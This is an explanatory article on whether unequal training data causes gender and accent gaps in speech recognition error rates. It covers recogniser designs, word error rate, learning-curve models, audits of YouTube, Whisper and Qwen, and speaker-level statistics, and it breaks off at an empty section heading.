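# Gender and accent gaps in speech recognition: is training data the main cause?

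## How speech recognisers are trained and how their errors are counted

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, or recognisers, are software that turns recorded speech into text, for uses such as dictation, voice assistants, meeting transcripts and video captions. Their accuracy has improved a great deal, but not evenly. Researchers have often measured higher error rates for some groups of speakers, such as Black Americans or people who learned English as a second language. Findings on women and men are more mixed. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) lists studies in which women fare worse, studies in which men do, and studies in which the answer changes with the subgroup. The usual explanation for all these differences is that the training data, the recordings from which a recogniser learns, contain too little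 speech from the groups who fare worse.

The harm a recognition error does depends on how the text is used. A wrong word in a caption is a nuisance to most viewers, but it matters more to a deaf viewer who relies on the captions alone. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, describes cases with higher stakes. In automatically scored job interviews, commercial recognisers transcribe second-language speakers less accurately than first-language speakers. In medical dictation, some studies report higher error rates for accented speech, and another reports mistakes in drug names and doses that could harm patients. It is plausible that accented doctors' notes contain dangerous mistakes more often, but this remains an inference from separate findings.

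### Learning from recordings and transcripts

Engineers train a recogniser on many recordings paired with transcripts. Software first cuts the audio into overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy in each frame at different frequencies. Ten seconds of speech become about a thousand rows of numbers. The network uses these numbers to produce text one letter or word fragment at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next letter or fragment.

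Training corrects those probabilities. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the standard method, in which the penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the fragment in the transcript. If that probability was 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; if it was 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the total penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection. Because the penalty depends on what the transcript has, the network also learns from the transcript's errors.

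Transcribing speech is expensive, but untranscribed speech is plentiful, so many developers train in two stages. In pre-training, they use a very large general collection of recordings, sometimes without any transcripts. When there are no transcripts, they hide stretches of the audio and train the network to predict what was there. In fine-tuning, they train the network further on a smaller, chosen set of recordings with transcripts. A group of speakers can be common in one stage and rare in the other, so anyone counting "the training data" has to specify the stage.

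### Three designs

Until deep learning took over, engineers assembled a recogniser from separately built parts. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, describe this classical design. An acoustic model estimates how well a stretch of audio fits each of the language's speech sounds. A pronunciation lexicon lists the sounds in every word, so that "knife" is *n*, *ay*, *f*. A language model, which can learn from text alone, estimates how likely a sequence of words is. Given the audio X, the system searches for the word sequence W with the highest value of

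P(X | W) × P(W)

where the acoustic model and the lexicon supply the first factor and the language model the second.

Each part of a recogniser can cause its own errors for a speaker, and engineers can fix the parts separately. *Accented Speech Recognition* (Hinsvark, Delworth and colleagues, 2021) notes that specialists write lexicons for standard dialects, which causes trouble with other accents. It also reports an experiment in which American speakers used a recogniser with a British acoustic model. Changing the recogniser's pronunciations lowered the error rate by 9.7 percentage points, and replacing the acoustic model with one trained on American speech lowered it by 19.3 points.

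End-to-end models replace the parts with a single neural network, trained as a whole on transcribed speech. In most of them, an encoder turns the frames into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise the audio. A decoder then writes the words piece by piece, using those vectors and the text it has already produced. These models have no hand-written lexicon or separate language model, but the decoder still learns from the transcripts which words tend to follow which, and it uses this knowledge to guess words when the audio is unclear.

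The best-known model of this kind is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of audio that they found on the internet with transcripts attached (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). About 438,000 hours were in English, 117,000 were transcribed speech in 96 other languages, and 125,000 were foreign speech with English translations. The team wrote rules to discard transcripts that looked machine-made, such as those all in capitals, and inspected the sources with the highest error rates by hand, but did not check every transcript. OpenAI published the model but not the training data, so outsiders cannot count the speakers of each gender or accent in it.

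Some end-to-end models, such as those trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), have no such decoder. A CTC network outputs one letter or a blank for each time step, and a simple rule then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. A blank between the two *n*'s keeps "dinner" from becoming "diner". Because CTC treats each step's output as independent of the others, the model learns very little about likely word sequences. A common example is Meta's wav2vec 2.0, which is pre-trained on untranscribed speech and usually fine-tuned with CTC.

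In the newest design, engineers join an audio encoder to a large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind chatbots, which has already learned from vast amounts of text. A small adapter converts the encoder's vectors into input the LLM accepts. According to *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), an LLM decoder has the same architecture as an ordinary one, but it learned from text first and could work as a text model on its own. The paper's leaderboard, a public ranking of recognisers, covered 86 systems in March 2026. Only 12 of the open models on it had LLM decoders, but six of the ten most accurate on short English recordings did.

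The amount of training audio has grown as the designs have changed. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) says the Chinese company Alibaba pre-trained the encoder of its Qwen3-ASR models on roughly 40 million hours of speech, mostly Chinese and English. That was too much to transcribe by hand, so other recognisers produced the labels. The company's later *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method, with Whisper among the labelling systems. At a later stage the engineers rebalanced about a million hours of better material across languages and Chinese dialects. They then had another recogniser transcribe the speech, and dropped every sample on which its output differed from the existing transcript by more than 30%. Such a filter gives cleaner transcripts on average, but it could also remove more speech from people whom recognisers already transcribe badly, since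 two recognisers are most likely to disagree on their recordings.

### Word error rate

To score a recogniser, researchers compare its output with a reference transcript, a text of the same recording that a human has made. They find the smallest number of changes that turns one text into the other and sort these into substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). With N as the number of words in the reference, the word error rate (WER) is

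WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a telephone call. The speaker said thirteen words, including "portable phone upstairs", which the recogniser transcribed as "portable form of stores", making two substitutions and one insertion. Over the whole utterance it made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, so the WER is 10/13, or 76.9%. The WER can exceed 100% if a recogniser inserts enough extra words.

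Word error rate is a crude measure because it counts an error in "of" the same as an error in "Tuesday", and any quirk of the reference transcript affects the score. Researchers usually remove punctuation and capitalisation from both the reference and the recogniser's output before counting errors.

To calculate an error rate for a whole group, researchers can pool all the group's recordings, or they can average within each speaker first and then across speakers. Herron and colleagues recommend averaging by speaker. If one woman contributed half of the women's recordings, pooling would give her half the weight in the women's error rate. For the same reason, the number of speakers limits what a study can detect more than the number of recordings does. Assuming that individuals' error rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, Herron and colleagues calculate that a study needs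 about 35 speakers per group to detect a difference of 10 points reliably. The number needed rises with the inverse square of the difference, so a 5-point gap requires about 140 per group. Many studies have far fewer, and recording each speaker for longer does not make up for it.

### Absolute and relative gaps

A gap between two groups can be a difference in percentage points or a ratio, and the two can point in opposite directions. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, ran nine recognisers on Fair-Speech, a collection from Meta in which American speakers all read the same prompted sentences and reported their own ethnicity. Four of the nine show the problem:

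| Recogniser | WER, white speakers | WER, Black speakers | Absolute gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Of the nine recognisers, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers, 8.45%, against 2.79% for white speakers. The gap between those rates in percentage points is little more than a third of wav2vec 2.0's, but the ratio between them is almost twice as large. Ginjala and colleagues call this the highest relative gap of the nine, although by their per-group figures the smaller Qwen3-ASR-0.6B has a higher one. The ratio rises whenever the error rate falls by a larger proportion for the better-served group, even if it falls for both. Whisper large-v3 comes closest to parity, but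 a Black speaker would still have fewer words to correct with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B.

The difference in points shows a user how many more words in a hundred will be wrong, while the ratio is more useful for judging whether two groups have shared equally in progress. Herron and colleagues describe a third measure, which expresses each group's WER as a percentage above or below the average for the whole test set, then subtracts the lowest percentage from the highest. On the Qwen3-ASR-1.7B results, where the overall WER is 4.73%, Black speakers come out 79% above the average and white speakers 41% below it, a gap of about 120. This is called the "WER gap" in the literature, and is easy to mistake for the difference in points, which here is 5.7.

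### Read and spontaneous speech

Recognisers make far fewer errors on people reading aloud than on people in conversation, who speak faster and less clearly. For strong systems of 2023–24, Jurafsky and Martin give a WER of 1.4% on the easier audiobook recordings of LibriSpeech, a standard test. The WER is 5.8% for telephone conversations between strangers, 11% for calls between family members, 16.2% for interviews with speakers of African American English (AAE), and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. AAE is a variety with its own regular pronunciation and grammar, spoken by many but not all Black Americans. The 16.2% doesn't isolate the effect of speaking AAE, because the interviews also differ from the phone calls in setting and equipment.

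LibriSpeech's makers divided the corpus by running an older recogniser on every speaker, then putting the half with the lower error rates in the "clean" portion and the rest in "other". The 1.4% error rate is for "clean", so it describes speakers whom a recogniser had already transcribed well and whose accents are closer to US English. On "other", the error rate is 2.6%.

When speakers from different groups read the same sentences, the differences between them are mostly in voice, pronunciation and recording quality, not grammar or vocabulary. Spontaneous speech includes differences in grammar and vocabulary too, which makes it closer to real use but makes the cause of a gap harder to isolate.

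### How studies label speakers

Some collections record the gender that speakers declare for themselves, including Common Voice, a large public set of sentences read by volunteers, and Fair-Speech. Where a collection has no such record, researchers assign a label from the speaker's name or voice, or use software to guess it. Studies nearly always compare two categories, female and male. Lin and colleagues count software that forces everyone into these two categories among the harms of speech technology, because it misgenders non-binary and transgender people. Most studies also report no error rates for these groups.

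Accent is harder to label, because it has no natural units. Strictly, an accent is a way of pronouncing a language, while a variety or dialect also differs in grammar and vocabulary, but Hinsvark and colleagues note that speech researchers use the words interchangeably. Some collections ask speakers to describe their own accent. Others go by country, although one corpus distinguishes fourteen accents within the British Isles alone. One test set that Hinsvark and colleagues considered as a possible standard had only country labels. Other collections record the speaker's first language (L1), often only as native or non-native (L1 or L2), which groups a fluent speaker who learned English at five with someone who began at forty. Broad labels can also hide a gap by averaging over different accents. One widely used test set has an "Asian" category that covers both South and East Asia, and in the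 Common Voice results of Ginjala and colleagues a single "African" group covers a continent. Ethnicity is a separate label, and does not record whether a Black speaker uses AAE.

Any of these labels can also be correlated with a factor nobody recorded. Herron and colleagues imagine a test set in which, by chance, one man in 20 has Parkinson's disease, which makes speech harder to recognise, but only one woman in 100. The recogniser would then seem biased against men. Where the records exist, researchers can avoid this problem by comparing women and men within the same age group, accent and recording conditions, though each division leaves fewer speakers in every group. Where the records don't exist, Herron and colleagues suggest an indirect check. Voices change little in middle age, so if a recogniser does much better on one middle-aged group than on another, the test set is probably unbalanced.

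## The training-data explanation and what it predicts

Because training lowers the total penalty over the whole collection, speakers who supply few recordings have little influence on the result. The network also gets few examples of how those speakers pronounce words. It is therefore natural to blame the training data when a group has a high error rate, but people who do so may be making any of three claims:

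- More speech from a group lowers the error rate for that group.
- Unequal representation causes most of the gap between groups.
- Equal representation would close the gap.

These claims need different evidence. Suppose engineers add Scottish recordings to the training data, and the error rate for Scottish speakers falls from 30% to 27% while the rate for everyone else stays at 10%. The added data helped, but most of the gap remains, and the experiment has not shown what caused it.

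### Positions in the literature

Hardly anyone disputes that more data usually help. Hinsvark and colleagues go further and attribute the poor recognition of accented speech to a shortage of accurately transcribed accented recordings, but they do not estimate how much of the gap the shortage explains. They also note that most of the work they surveyed dealt with pronunciation and neglected differences in grammar, vocabulary and spelling, so it offers little evidence on whether those differences are an alternative explanation.

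In *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) call the selection, sourcing and annotation of training data the most consequential decisions about language that developers of speech recognisers make. Their argument concerns power and priorities, and they report no new measurements. It also covers more than which speakers the data represent, because annotation includes the rules transcribers follow. They argue that developers also favour some varieties over others through error metrics, language models and deployment.

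Other researchers list several causes and do not rank them. Feng, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Towards inclusive automatic speech recognition*, who trained and tested recognisers for Dutch and Mandarin, name seven:

- too little speech from the group in the training data;
- wide variation within the group, which can keep errors high even if a recogniser learns only from that group's speech;
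- transcripts that treat groups differently;
- a dialect that is far from the others in the data;
- poorer recording equipment;
- the design of the recogniser;
- choices that developers make before they collect any data, such as how they frame the problem.

They still call balanced data the most obvious remedy, citing, among others, Koenecke and colleagues (2020), who audited commercial recognisers on the speech of Black and white Americans. But in their own experiments, the number of hours of speech from women and men did not explain the gender results.

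Lin and colleagues sort the causes into data, model and deployment, and conclude that a system's fairness is "not reducible to its training data alone". Many of the causes they classify as data do not concern how much speech a group contributed. For example, they cite Markl and McNulty (2022) for the observation that broadcast archives more often record women in formal, scripted settings and men in spontaneous conversation. Women could therefore have half the hours and still be poorly represented in conversational speech. Lin and colleagues also cite Markl and McNulty for the view that choosing which varieties to include and document establishes whose speech counts as normal. They cite Choi and Choi (2025) for a similar criticism of recognisers that enforce a standard variety and so press speakers to sound alike. Both criticisms concern how the field treats language, and would stand even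 if equal hours closed every gap.

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing who is responsible for a bias with where it enters the system. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on algorithmic bias, separates these questions. A company can be responsible for a gap that came entirely from its data, since it chose the data. According to the paper, bias can enter at several stages, including data gathering and model design.

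### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a model's error against the amount of data it learned from. For many kinds of model, including deep neural networks, the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give each group its own curve:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training examples from the group, α sets how much error data can remove, and β sets how quickly data remove it. δ is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. Researchers have measured a learning curve of roughly this shape for speakers of Jamaican Patois.

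Chen and colleagues also divide each group's error into three parts. *Variance* is the error that comes from learning from one limited sample, since a different sample would have produced a different model. More data reduce it. *Bias*, in the statistical sense, is the error that remains when a type of model cannot fit the group's patterns, however much data it has. *Noise* is the error that even the best possible model would make given the same input. In speech, a word cut off by a bad phone line would count as noise, and a better line would help but more training recordings would not. With unlimited data the variance disappears, so the floor consists of bias and noise.

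The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in variance, bias and noise. These differences can cancel out. If the training data contained less speech from women but women articulated more clearly, a recogniser might have the same error rate for both sexes. An audit would then show no gap, even though the shortage of data was making the recogniser less accurate for women than it could have been.

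Chen and colleagues tried this on three prediction tasks, none involving speech, with different results. The first model used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. It missed high earners more often among women than among men, and this difference shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. The fitted curves implied that a difference of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. The second model predicted ratings from book reviews and made larger errors for female authors. The team estimated that adding reviews of books by the less represented gender might remove this difference completely. The third model predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. Its error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, compared with 71% for white patients.

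Estimates of the floor need caution because a small change in the fitted curve can move the floor a lot. This happens because, at realistic amounts of data, the error that more data would remove is usually much larger than the floor. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Representation Matters* when they used fitted curves to plan a collection of book reviews. From each of ten pilot samples of 5,000 reviews, they calculated how to divide a new set of 40,000 between two genres. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

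### Share and amount

A group's share of the data and its absolute amount are easy to confuse. A thousand hours is 10% of a 10,000-hour collection but only 1% of a 100,000-hour one. Rolf and colleagues put both the group's own data and the total into one formula:

error = σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

The first term depends on n_g, the number of examples from the group itself, and the second depends on n, the number of examples from everyone. If τ is large, a group gains a lot from other people's data. This is plausible for accents, since Indian and American speakers of English share most of their vocabulary and many of their sounds. According to the formula, adding 90,000 hours of other people's speech would lower the group's error or leave it unchanged, even though the group's share of the data would fall from 10% to 1%.

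Data from other groups can also make a model less accurate for a given group. Lin and colleagues point out that in ordinary training the largest groups dominate the updates to the network's weights. A recogniser with limited capacity may then fit those groups at the expense of everyone else, so that having a small share of the data is a disadvantage in itself. Rolf and colleagues found an example in a model that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed benign lesions. Removing them raised the model's score on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 is perfect.

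How much a group gains from its own data varies from task to task. When Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to five datasets, error on animal pictures depended almost entirely on how many of them were in the training set, while book-rating predictions for each genre gained more from the total number of reviews than from the number in that genre. In the two image tasks, overall error rose sharply when one group's share was very small, for instance when animals made up less than 10% of the pictures, but hardly changed over the middle range of shares.

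In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models already trained on general data and fine-tuned each on eleven datasets of the same size, varying only one group's share, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Some groups gained nothing from a larger share. A chest X-ray model was as accurate on older patients when fine-tuned on none of them as when fine-tuned only on them. A skin lesion model, by contrast, was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when fine-tuned on none of them. Neither a group's rarity in the earlier training data nor a high initial error rate predicted whether it would gain from a larger share.

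Their explanation is that a group's share of the training data matters when the pre-trained model already represents the two groups very differently. They proved a limited version of this: if the representations are nearly the same, retraining only the model's last layer on a different mix of the groups cannot change either group's accuracy by much. The experiments covered images and text. If the result carries over to speech, fine-tuning on more women's or more accented speech will help most where the recogniser's encoder represents the groups very differently.

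### Hooker's objection

Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, disputes the common view that data are the main cause of biased models, partly because real data are messy and developers cannot anticipate every feature that will cause harm. *Bias in the Machine?*, a later paper on AI ethics, restates this point, saying that developers can fix bias through data only if they know in advance which attributes matter and have complete, reliable labels for them. Speech corpora often lack such labels. Lin and colleagues cite a survey of 66 open corpora in which more than a third did not record speakers' gender.

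Hooker also objects that developers' choices about the model, such as how long to train it or whether to use differential privacy, can change accuracy for groups with little data. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, which protects individuals but makes it harder to learn patterns that appear in only a few people's data. Lin and colleagues report a similar effect in devices that listen for a spoken command. Pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller, could sharply widen the gap between women and men when it removed more than half of the weights.

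Rolf and colleagues, writing shortly before Hooker, supply the best evidence on the other side. They compared changing the mix of the data with changing the training method, for example by giving a rare group's examples more weight. Weighting helped most when a group had very little data, but it helped less than a well-composed training set did, and its benefit shrank once the mix was good. They concluded that the composition of the data was the most consistent determinant of performance. This supports putting data first when developers can collect more of it, which Hooker doubts they can always do.

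The two positions are also more compatible than they look. Hooker's examples are of design choices that hurt *underrepresented* groups, so the harm depends on both the design and the data imbalance, and a developer could remove it by changing either one. It therefore makes little sense to divide such a gap into a share due to data and a share due to design.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, and show how the three claims can come apart. Suppose that a recogniser's WER for a group is

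error = floor + 60 × hours^(−0.3)

where the hours are those of the group's own speech in the training data. Group A has 9,000 hours and group B has 1,000. Group A's floor is 4%. Group B's is either the same or 8%, perhaps because its members often speak over poor phone lines. The gaps below were worked out before rounding.

| Hours, A / B | WER, A | WER, B (floor 4) | Gap | WER, B (floor 8) | Gap |
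|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 / 1,000 | 7.9% | 11.6% | 3.6 | 15.6% | 7.6 |
| 5,000 / 5,000 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0 | 12.7% | 4.0 |
| 9,000 / 9,000 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 0 | 11.9% | 4.0 |
| 90,000 / 10,000 | 6.0% | 7.8% | 1.8 | 11.8% | 5.8 |

If the two groups have equal error floors, equal hours of training data close the gap. If group B's floor is 8%, equal hours remove 3.6 of the 7.6 points, or 48%, and leave 4.0. More data could not then bring B level with A, because B's error rate would never fall below 8% and A's is already 7.9%. In either case, B's errors would fall quickly over the first few thousand extra hours, so that early drop would not show whether the floors are equal.

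As a working definition, unequal representation is the main cause of the gap if retraining the same recogniser with equal representation of the two groups would remove more than half of it. In the example, it meets this definition when the floors are equal and falls just short when they are not.

The answer depends on the size of the collection. In the last row of the table, both groups have ten times as much speech as in the first row. B's share is still 10%, but the gap is smaller. With unequal floors, equal hours would remove 1.8 of the 5.8 points, or 31%. If the floors do differ, data shortages should explain less of the remaining gap as collections grow. A finding about a recogniser trained on a few hundred hours may therefore not hold for one trained on millions.

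It also depends on what "equal" means. The formula counts only hours, but a recogniser would learn less about an accent from 5,000 hours of speech by fifty people than from the same hours by 5,000 people. A developer who cares only about average accuracy would also not choose equal hours. A result from Rolf and colleagues implies that if B makes up 10% of users and the two curves have the same shape, giving B about 16% of the data minimises average error. This is more than B's share of users, because extra hours reduce error more for a group that has few, but it is still far less than half.

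### What the rival explanations predict

If unequal representation is the main cause, a recogniser trained mostly on one gender should do worse on the other. Accent gaps should be largest for the accents with the least speech in the training data, except those that closely resemble a common accent.

**Acoustic differences** are differences in the sound itself, such as pitch, speaking rate, clarity of articulation and distortion from the equipment. If some voices are inherently harder to recognise, the gap should survive equal training and favour the same group in recognisers trained on different mixes of speakers. Men and women with similar voices should have similar error rates, and changing the audio should change the gap. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that the codecs used to compress telephone speech degrade women's voices more than men's. If so, women should lose more accuracy than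 men when the same recordings pass through a phone line. Lin and colleagues also report that models trained mostly on men generalise poorly to women's pitch range. Equal training data should fix that problem, so this finding supports the training-data explanation even though the difference is acoustic.

**Grammar and model design** should matter most for varieties that differ from the standard in more than pronunciation. A decoder that has learned mostly from standard text gives a dialect sentence a low probability and may replace it with a standard one. If this causes the gap, it should be larger in spontaneous speech than when everyone reads the same sentences, and smaller in recognisers without a decoder. Training the decoder on text in the dialect should narrow the gap without new recordings. Accuracy should differ little between women and men who speak the same variety. If other aspects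 of the design matter, two kinds of recogniser trained on identical recordings should have different gaps. More training speech may not help at all with some design problems. Lin and colleagues argue this about the fixed set of word fragments from which models such as Whisper build their output, though their evidence concerns whole languages, not accents.

**Transcription practice** can create a gap in the scoring. If a transcriber changes "she working" to "she is working", a recogniser that writes exactly what the speaker said is marked wrong. If this contributes to the gap, scoring the same output against a more faithful transcript should change it, and the errors should cluster on hesitations, repeated words and non-standard forms. A member of the team behind the Dutch and Mandarin experiments noticed that the transcripts of a Dutch corpus tended to tidy up children's slips but keep those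 of non-native adults, including their false starts. Feng and colleagues offer this as an anecdote, not a measurement. Transcribers can cause the same problem in the training data, and adding more recordings with the same kind of transcript would only reinforce it.

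## Audits comparing women and men

In an audit, researchers run a trained recogniser on recordings of labelled speakers and compare the groups' error rates. Many speech collections contain less speech from women than from men, as Garnerin and colleagues found in 2019 for French broadcasts, so if training data is the main cause, error rates should be higher for women. Some audits find this, but several of the largest find higher error rates for men.

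### YouTube captions

The best-known evidence that recognisers favour men comes from YouTube's automatic captions. Tatman (2017), in *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, used "accent tag" videos, in which people say where they come from and read out words whose pronunciation varies, such as "caramel", "pecan" and "route". Tatman chose eight women and eight men from each of five places in the study, which were California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland. Across the 80 speakers, WER was higher for women than for men, and the difference was statistically significant. The gap was widest among speakers from New Zealand and New England, and the captions were not reliably better for women in any region. In an earlier analysis by Tatman, from 2016, YouTube captioned 47% of women's words correctly and 60% of men's, according to the Eticas Foundation.

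The task was unusually hard because a word list gives a recogniser no context, so differences in voice and pronunciation probably matter more than in ordinary speech. To test whether pitch explained the gender gap, Tatman recorded one woman reading the list, shifted her pitch up and down by as much as 60 hertz, and uploaded all seven versions. YouTube made only nine errors in 434 words, and pitch had no significant effect. With one clear speaker and so few errors, however, the test was unlikely to detect an effect. Tatman suggested unbalanced training data as a possible cause but could not check because YouTube's system is proprietary.

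Later that year, *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017) compared YouTube's captions with Microsoft's Bing Speech on four American dialects. Neither system's error rate differed reliably between women and men, although YouTube's error rate did differ by dialect and race. This second study did not include New Zealand, where one of the two widest gender gaps had appeared.

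More recent captions have been more accurate for women. *Fair or Fare?* (Dubois, Holliday and colleagues, 2024) tested seven social media and videoconferencing platforms, including YouTube and Zoom, on 194 hours of TED talks by 846 people. The average WER was 7.6% for men and 5.9% for women, and it was higher for men on every platform. On YouTube the difference was 2.1 percentage points. The gender gap across the platforms persisted when the team controlled for race, first language and speaking rate. The researchers labelled gender using the pronouns on speakers' Wikipedia pages or, failing that, their own judgement.

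The 2017 and 2024 results are not enough to show that YouTube's bias reversed, because the first test used lists of isolated words and the second used rehearsed talks. Dubois and colleagues suspect that the talks themselves favour women, who may speak more carefully in formal settings where they expect to be stereotyped. Adda-Decker and Lamel offered a similar explanation in 2005.

### Nineteen languages

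Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, audited OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T, a model that both transcribes and translates speech, in 19 languages from eight families. They used three datasets. Common Voice and Fleurs contain people reading sentences aloud, while VoxPopuli contains speeches from the European Parliament and covered 11 of the languages. For each language, model and dataset they calculated

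gap = 100 × (women's WER − men's WER) / men's WER

so a gap of −10 means that women's error rate was a tenth lower than men's. For Japanese and Yoruba they counted wrong characters instead of wrong words. To keep the comparison fair, they drew equal numbers of women's and men's recordings at random, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results.

On average, both models recognised women better on Fleurs and VoxPopuli. Common Voice had no such pattern, as some wide gaps favoured women and others favoured men. The two models had similar gaps in most languages on VoxPopuli, but their gaps often differed on the read speech in Fleurs and Common Voice, even though they transcribed the same recordings.

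Attanasio and colleagues also counted recordings above a given error rate, because a relative gap does not show how often a transcript will be useless. If a transcript is unusable when more than 20% of its words are wrong, Whisper would produce unusable transcripts for 50% of men's recordings and 40% of women's in the Arabic part of Fleurs. In Dutch, the shares would be equal.

The team found that women and men differed in pitch, loudness and speaking rate in most of the datasets and languages, but these differences explained little of the gap. The three features together accounted for an average of 24% of the variation in the gap, which is close to what chance would produce. Three unrelated features would account for about 17% of the variation among 19 languages by chance, and 30% among 11. One exception was SeamlessM4T, whose gaps on VoxPopuli had a correlation of −0.83 with pitch. The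 three features accounted for an average of 3% of the variation in the error rates of individual sentences. Word choice explained little more. The mix of nouns, verbs and other word classes, the number of names and the density of content words together accounted for 9% of the variation in error rates.

Attanasio and colleagues found that the gap did track how well probes could tell women from men using the output of Whisper's encoder on Common Voice. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal states to find out what information they contain. The better the probes did in a language, the more the gap favoured women, with a correlation of −0.65 over the 19 languages. With so few languages, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and −0.85. They ran this analysis on only one model and one dataset.

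It is also unclear what the correlation means. The probes' success was almost unrelated to the error rate for either gender alone. A network can contain information that it never uses, so *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) proposes a more direct test, erasing the gender information from the internal states and measuring how much recognition worsens. Attanasio and colleagues suggest that such erasure might reduce gender gaps. Their correlation gives little reason to expect this, since Whisper did relatively worse on women in the languages where gender was hardest to detect.

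Common Voice also lets speakers choose a label other than male or female. Attanasio and colleagues compared these speakers with men in the five languages that had enough recordings to attempt it:

| Model | Catalan | German | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 4.7 | 37.2 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 5.2 |
| SeamlessM4T | 52.8 | 17.2 | 38.7 | 11.4 | −0.5 |

The figures are relative gaps, and a positive gap means more errors for speakers who chose "other". Most are positive and some are very large, but the number of recordings behind them ranges from only 8 in Catalan to 86 in Spanish. One person with a poor microphone could produce a gap this large.

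### Speakers as the unit of evidence

Small numbers of speakers can also make ordinary comparisons of women and men unreliable. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (Liu, Veliche and Peng, 2021) reports results for a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech and tested on the two standard test sets, "clean" and "other". Men's WER was 14% lower than women's on "clean" but 34% higher on "other". Both differences were statistically significant by the usual method, which treats every recording as a separate piece of evidence.

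The recordings aren't independent, however, because they come from only 40 speakers in one set and 33 in the other. If one man mumbles, he mumbles in all of his recordings. Liu, Veliche and Peng showed the effect in simulated data where two groups had identical true error rates. With 100 speakers per group and large differences between individuals, the usual method found a significant gap in 42.6% of the simulations, when it should have found one in only 5%.

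Their remedy is a mixed-effects Poisson regression, which models the number of errors in each recording:

log(expected errors) = log(number of words) + group effect + other factors + speaker effect

The group effect is the difference researchers want to measure, such as the one between women and men. The other factors can include anything else researchers have recorded, such as age. The speaker effect is a "random" effect, meaning that the model assumes each person's tendency to cause errors is drawn from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. In the simulations, the regression reduced the false alarm rate to about 5%. On LibriSpeech, neither gender gap remained significant.

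Liu (2026), in *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, found the same reversal in Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio. Its WER was 4.5% for women and 3.2% for men on "clean", and 5.9% for women and 6.9% for men on "other". Again, both gaps lost significance once the regression included speakers. Liu also added a numerical summary of what each sentence was about, which cut men's apparent excess errors on "other" from 12% to 2%. The original gap there was therefore probably due partly to the men reading harder sentences.

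*AHELM* (2025), a benchmark of 14 models that process audio directly and three that pair a recogniser with a text model, also found that gender gaps depend on the test set. Most systems had no significant gap. Three did significantly better on women's speech in Fleurs, and a different three did significantly better on men's speech in LibriSpeech.

The number of speakers an audit needs follows from a short calculation, which Herron and colleagues set out. Suppose that each group has n speakers, and that individuals' error rates have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n), which is how far it typically strays from the true difference by chance. To be significant at the two-sided 5% level, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true difference, δ, must be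 larger still, by another 0.84 standard errors. Rearranging gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

With σ = 15 points and δ = 10 points, this gives the 35 speakers per group mentioned earlier. Herron and colleagues call the test one-sided, but 35 is the sample size for a two-sided test. A one-sided test would need only about 28 speakers per group.

Rearranged, the formula gives the smallest gap that a study of a given size can reliably detect. If error rates varied as much as in this example, Tatman's full sample of 40 women and 40 men was large enough to detect a gap of at least about 9 points, while the eight women and eight men in each region were enough to detect only a gap of at least about 21 points. The regional differences in the gender gap are therefore much less certain than the overall gap.

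### American speakers and confounding

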